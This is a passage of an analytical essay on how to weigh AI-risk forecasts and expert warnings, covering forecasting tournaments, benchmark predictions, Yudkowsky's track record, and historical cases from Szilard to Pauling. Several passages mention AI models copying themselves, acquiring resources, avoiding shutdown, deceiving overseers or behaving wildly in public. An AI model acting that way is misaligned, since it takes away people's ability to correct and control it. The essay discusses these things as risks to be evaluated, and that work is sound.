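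Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The institute also asked about the next thousand years, this time including disasters that kill at least half of humanity and leave the rest much worse off. The worried group put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong, and a person who reports 0.1% by 2100 could still accept the risk claim.

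By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
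| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters by more. One mistake, expecting language models to improve slowly, would produce all four misses, so it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence that favours the specialists by perhaps 3 to 1. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1.

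Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and clean energy, the groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also found no relationship between individuals' accuracy and how worried they were about the long-term risks. The four AI results are a reason to prefer the specialists' forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but not much of a reason to prefer their 3% to the other group's 0.38%.

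The institute now surveys a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In 2026 it concluded from recent test results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the institute's summary of a February survey left out important qualifications. That dispute was over when AI will forecast better than superforecasters do. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

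Forecasters can also overcorrect. They expected higher scores on AI tests in 2025 than the models achieved, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology. In a survey that Kokotajlo's team cites, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of the year was 88%, and the best model got 81%. The same forecasters underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half, so people don't always overestimate how quickly businesses will adopt AI.

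### How to use a bad record

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought many people were deferring too much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considered disaster almost certain. His June 2022 essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reviewed Yudkowsky's old forecasts. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably to wipe out humanity. A few years later he thought his own small institute had a real chance of building superhuman AI within about a decade. In 2008 he was still arguing that a small team with the right ideas could make a sudden leap, whereas progress since then has needed enormous amounts of computing power.

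Garfinkel admitted focusing on the failures, because he thought readers already gave Yudkowsky plenty of credit for his successes. Critics replied that Yudkowsky had long since disowned what he wrote as a very young man. They also asked how other people's forecasts from those years would look if searched the same way. Hinton, like almost all AI researchers, was not thinking seriously in 2008 about whether people could control superhuman AI.

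The critics were right to ask for a comparison. Anyone who brings up Hinton's forecast about radiologists whenever he speaks should be equally willing to bring up LeCun's forecast about the table. Yudkowsky's confident prediction of extinction by nanotechnology is a reason not to take his confidence about AI on trust. Garfinkel used the old forecasts to decide how much to defer to Yudkowsky, but said that Yudkowsky's arguments still had to be judged on their merits.

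### Forecasts about control

Nearly all of these forecasts were about how capable AI would become or how people would use it. Only the first of the four steps to an existential catastrophe depends directly on capability, so the specialists could predict every test score correctly and still be wrong about whether people would lose control of AI, whether anyone would correct the failure, and whether the harm would be permanent.

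Some of the predictions in *AI 2027* about behaviour and security were too reassuring. The team expected that by late 2025 chatbots would no longer behave as wildly in public as Microsoft's Bing chatbot had in 2023, unless users encouraged them. It now lists a possible counterexample from July 2025, when Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly provoked it. The team also imagined that by mid-2026 the leading company would be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. In August it doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had reached that level, because neither was secure against today's AI agents. Two misses are too few to establish a pattern, but in both cases a team known for its pessimism had expected companies to be more careful than they were.

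The sceptics in the institute's smaller project gave about a 1% chance that by 2030 an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. That finding would be more direct evidence about control than any exam result, and the sceptics said it would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.1% to 1%.

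## What do earlier conversions and warnings by scientists show?

Nobody can yet check a forecast that people will lose control of AI. But scientists in other fields have publicly changed their minds or warned about their own work, and in some of those cases we now know whether they were right. For each case, we can ask whether the person had relevant expertise, what they lost by speaking out, what new evidence prompted them, and how the claim turned out.

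| Case | Expertise | Cost | What prompted it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, 1939: a nuclear chain reaction is possible | Nuclear physicist | $2,000, which he borrowed | The discovery of fission | Right |
| Joseph Rotblat, 1944: left the atomic bomb project | Nuclear physicist | High | Signs that Germany had given up its bomb | Not a forecast |
| Paul Berg and colleagues, 1974: combining DNA from different species might be dangerous | Leading molecular biologists | A pause in their own research | A powerful new technique | The harm didn't appear |
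| Richard Muller, 2011–12: the Earth is warming, as climatologists said | Physicist | Some of his allies | His own analysis of the temperature records | Right |
| Linus Pauling, 1970s: huge doses of vitamin C treat colds and cancer | Chemist | Respect among doctors | His own experience, then weak studies | Mostly wrong |

### Szilard's afternoon with the radium

In a chain reaction, each atom that a neutron hits gives off more neutrons, which hit more atoms. Szilard spent years looking for an element that would do this. On 21 December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea. A few weeks later he heard that chemists in Germany had split uranium, and he changed his mind at once, according to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*.

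Enrico Fermi called it a remote possibility and put the chance at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Szilard needed a gram of radium to find out who was right. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy friend and rented the radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn set up their equipment at Columbia University and saw the neutrons within an afternoon.

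Fermi's group also found the neutrons, using a different experimental design but Szilard's neutron source. A French team also confirmed that uranium releases about two neutrons for each one it absorbs, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. After that March, outsiders could rely on these results instead of having to choose between Szilard's hunch and Fermi's doubts.

The neutrons established only one step, though. Szilard and Fermi next convinced themselves that uranium in water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, pointed out that the water would absorb too many neutrons. Szilard turned to graphite, and the first reactor ran on 2 December 1942 (Byers, 2002, *Fermi and Szilard*). Szilard had also feared, reasonably, that Germany would build a bomb first, but by the winter of 1943–44 intelligence sources reported no evidence of a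 German bomb project. He was right that a chain reaction was possible, but too pessimistic about what Germany would do with it. The case for existential risk from AI also depends on judgements about both what is technically possible and what people will do with it.

Szilard wanted to keep his results secret so that Germany couldn't use them. A scientist who believes something is dangerous may have a good reason to hide the data that would convince everyone else. AI companies now withhold data too, often for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't always tell whether the reason is commercial or a concern about danger.

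### Rotblat's official excuse

Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Hitler would get one first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its attempt, so he asked to leave. Holdren writes in *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

Rotblat's new evidence about Germany changed his mind about whether building the bomb was justified, but it had no bearing on whether the bomb would work or how much damage it would do. People who resign from AI companies may likewise have changed their minds about taking part but not about the size of the danger.

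Rotblat's departure would also have misled anyone who tried to interpret it at the time. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that security officers had a thick file on him and accused him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He showed that the accusation was false, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

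His colleagues' decision to stay was no easier to interpret. Some were curious to see whether their calculations were right, and others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed with Rotblat that the project should have stopped, but stayed because they feared for their careers.

### The biologists who paused

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about an experiment that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning. Berg's group wanted to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack was afraid that the experiment might give people cancer (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*).

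By 1974 biologists could copy pieces of DNA from almost any organism and join them into what they called recombinant DNA. In July, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. They worried about new infectious DNA whose properties "cannot be completely predicted in advance" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). Many scientists were annoyed, but everyone observed the pause. In February 1975 participants at an international meeting in Asilomar, California, decided that the work could resume under strict rules.

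These scientists were highly credible by most of the usual tests. They knew the technique better than anyone, and they warned against their own interests, since many of them badly wanted to do the experiments. Yet Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports hundreds of millions of experiments without incident and no documented hazard to public health. He concludes that the scientists who had seen no risk at all were correct.

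Berg helped organise the meeting, so he has a reason to present the episode as a success, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how groundless his own fears were. The strict rules might explain why nothing went wrong at first, but they can't explain the later record, because governments relaxed them as evidence accumulated. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that by 1995 most such experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them.

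The letter's signers asked for time to find out whether there was a danger, rather than predicting a disaster, and they had few data either way. If a fair estimate of the chance of serious harm in 1974 was 5%, asking for a pause was sensible, and the good outcome doesn't prove anyone wrong. But the episode does show that a field's leading researchers can sincerely fear a danger that doesn't exist, and make sacrifices because of it. Warnings about losing control of AI also come from knowledgeable people with a plausible mechanism and little direct evidence. One difference is that the biologists could test the organisms they were worried about, while AI researchers can test today's models but are mostly worried about systems that don't exist yet.

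### Muller and Pauling outside their fields

Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, suspected that climatologists had got the temperature record wrong. Many weather stations stood in poor locations or in cities, which are warmer than the countryside, and researchers had used only some of the available stations. In 2010 he started Berkeley Earth, a project to redo the calculation with data from more than 30,000 stations. A foundation set up by Charles Koch, whose companies refine oil, paid part of the cost.

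The new record closely matched the old ones. In October 2011 Muller announced that the warming was real, and in July 2012 he wrote in *The New York Times* that he was a converted sceptic and that people were almost entirely the cause. His team published its data and its code. His evidence about the cause was weaker, because it rested mainly on how well the temperature curve followed the rise in carbon dioxide. Judith Curry, a climatologist who had worked with the team, found that argument unconvincing, though other researchers had much better evidence for the same conclusion.

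The headlines also exaggerated his conversion. In 2003 he had already written that carbon dioxide would prove to be the greatest pollutant in history. His doubts were mostly about the quality of the measurements, and he resolved them by checking the data.

Pauling, whose claims about vitamin C are a standard example of an expert straying outside his field, also had data. In 1976 he and the surgeon Ewan Cameron compared 100 dying cancer patients who had taken vitamin C with 1,000 earlier patients who hadn't, and reported that those who took it lived about four times as long. But nobody had assigned the patients at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. When the Mayo Clinic ran a randomised trial, it found no benefit. Pauling objected that most of those patients had already had chemotherapy, which might have stopped the vitamin from working. The clinic ran another trial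 with patients who hadn't had chemotherapy and again found no benefit, but Pauling still didn't accept the result.

He was slightly closer to the truth about colds. Harri Hemilä and Elizabeth Chalker's 2013 review of the trials found that taking vitamin C regularly doesn't stop most people from catching colds, but shortens adults' colds by about 8%.

### What could other people check?

We can't tell which scientists were right from their expertise or from how much they sacrificed. Berg and his colleagues were experts in the field they warned about, but the danger they feared wasn't there. Muller, a physicist, was right about the climate, though his question was about statistics and measurement, which physicists are trained to answer. Rotblat gave up the most, but he did so for a moral decision. Szilard was right about the chain reaction, and he only had to take out a loan.

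Szilard and Muller both produced measurements that other people could repeat. Pauling did too, in a way, but he was wrong. Publishing data lets other people check whether a convert is right, and once they have, the convert's reputation hardly matters. Until then, a listener should treat the data as potential evidence. A listener can also watch how the convert responds to the result. Muller accepted an answer he hadn't expected, while Pauling found a reason to reject each trial that went against him.

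Hinton and Bengio have made some claims that others can check, such as that identical networks can pool what they learn. Neither has produced an experiment comparable to Szilard's with radium to support the claim that people will lose control of AI. The closest evidence comes from evaluators who test whether models deceive their overseers or break out of their limits.

### Why famous cases mislead

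People remember these stories because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often scientists' warnings are correct. Suppose scientists have given 100 serious warnings about their own technologies, and 20 of them were right. If people still talk about nine in ten of the correct warnings but only one in ten of the false ones, a reader will have heard of 18 correct warnings and 8 false ones. The reader will think such warnings are right about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

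MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a 72-page study of Szilard by Katja Grace. MIRI wanted to check his story because people had cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted to reduce the risk. A physicist who had spent 1939 warning about a bomb that turned out to be impossible would probably not have been studied at such length, so we can't use Szilard's case to estimate how often scientists' warnings are right.

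A story can also be memorable because the expert was wrong. Pauling's case is famous partly because he had two Nobel Prizes, while people rarely tell stories about the many laureates who took up a new subject and made sensible remarks about it. The cases in the table were likewise chosen because they turned out differently, so two correct claims out of four is not a success rate. Estimating one would require listing warnings before their outcomes were known and then following all of them.

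### What persuades an audience

Psychologists have tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they say something unexpected. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken gave students the same speech, in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. Some students read that the candidate had a background in business or was addressing the company's supporters. Others read that he was an environmentalist talking to environmentalists. Students found the speech less biased and more persuasive when it went against what they had expected him to say.

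The students reasoned much as Calvert's leader does with a biased adviser, and they were right up to a point. But the candidate had only said something unexpected, without changing his mind, so the experiment didn't test what a conversion adds.

In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues tested messages from a real convert. Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops before he came to support them. In spring 2017, the researchers showed each of 727 American adults one of three videos cut from a talk he gave in 2013. In the first, which lasted 90 seconds, he only made the case for GM crops. In the second, about as long, he listed his old beliefs, called them myths and gave his new ones. The third, just over three minutes long, added his account of how he had changed his mind.

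Hearing about the conversion hardly affected how credible people found him. On a seven-point scale, the short conversion video raised his rating by 0.02 points and the long one by 0.13, and either difference could easily be chance. But people who saw either conversion video rated his arguments about 0.28 points stronger than people who saw the plain one. Those who rated the arguments as stronger also had more favourable attitudes to GM crops, by 0.53 points for each point of argument strength. Multiplying the two gives the effect that passed through the arguments:

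0.28 × 0.53 ≈ 0.15

That is about a fifth of a standard deviation on the researchers' attitude scale, a small effect. They conclude that conversion messages persuade people through strong arguments rather than the speaker's credibility.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Lyons and colleagues don't report the overall difference in attitudes between the videos, but the effects they do report add up to roughly 0.08 points for the short conversion video and 0.13 for the long one, or between a tenth and a sixth of a standard deviation. With about 200 people per video in the analysis, differences that small could be due to chance. The measure of argument strength also included whether an argument had made people feel confident about GM crops, which is close to measuring their attitude. And 54% of the people who saw the plain video thought that Lynas had changed his mind,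 although he never said so in it. Many people in the comparison group may therefore have already given him any extra credit they would give a convert.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the conversion from the effect of the rebuttal. In both conversion videos, Lynas stated the case against GM crops and then answered it, which someone who had never changed his mind could also do. Lyons credits the "two-sided nature" of the message, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. A fairer test would include a speaker who answered the same objections but had always supported GM crops.

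In *Re-Routing Persuasion*, Conlin, Kumble and colleagues later tested conversion messages on American adults who hadn't been vaccinated against COVID-19. The messages improved attitudes to the vaccine more than one-sided messages did, but didn't directly reduce resistance to getting it. According to KU News' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations*, the researchers think people recognised their own doubts in the speaker's and so looked more closely at the arguments.

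A conversion doesn't persuade everyone. Before Berkeley Earth had finished its work, the blogger Anthony Watts, a prominent critic of the temperature record, promised to accept whatever Muller found, but he then rejected the result.

We can learn little about the quality of the evidence from how persuasive a convert is. All three Lynas videos contained the same four claims for GM crops, but people found the claims stronger in some videos than in others. Berg believes that scientists won the public's trust in the 1970s by raising the alarm about their own work. That was a good reason to think them honest, but as far as anyone can tell, the danger they warned of didn't exist. Omohundro had published Hinton's main worry about AI long before Hinton took it up. A listener who was unmoved by Omohundro but alarmed by Hinton may have learned something from Hinton's expertise, or may just have preferred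 his story.
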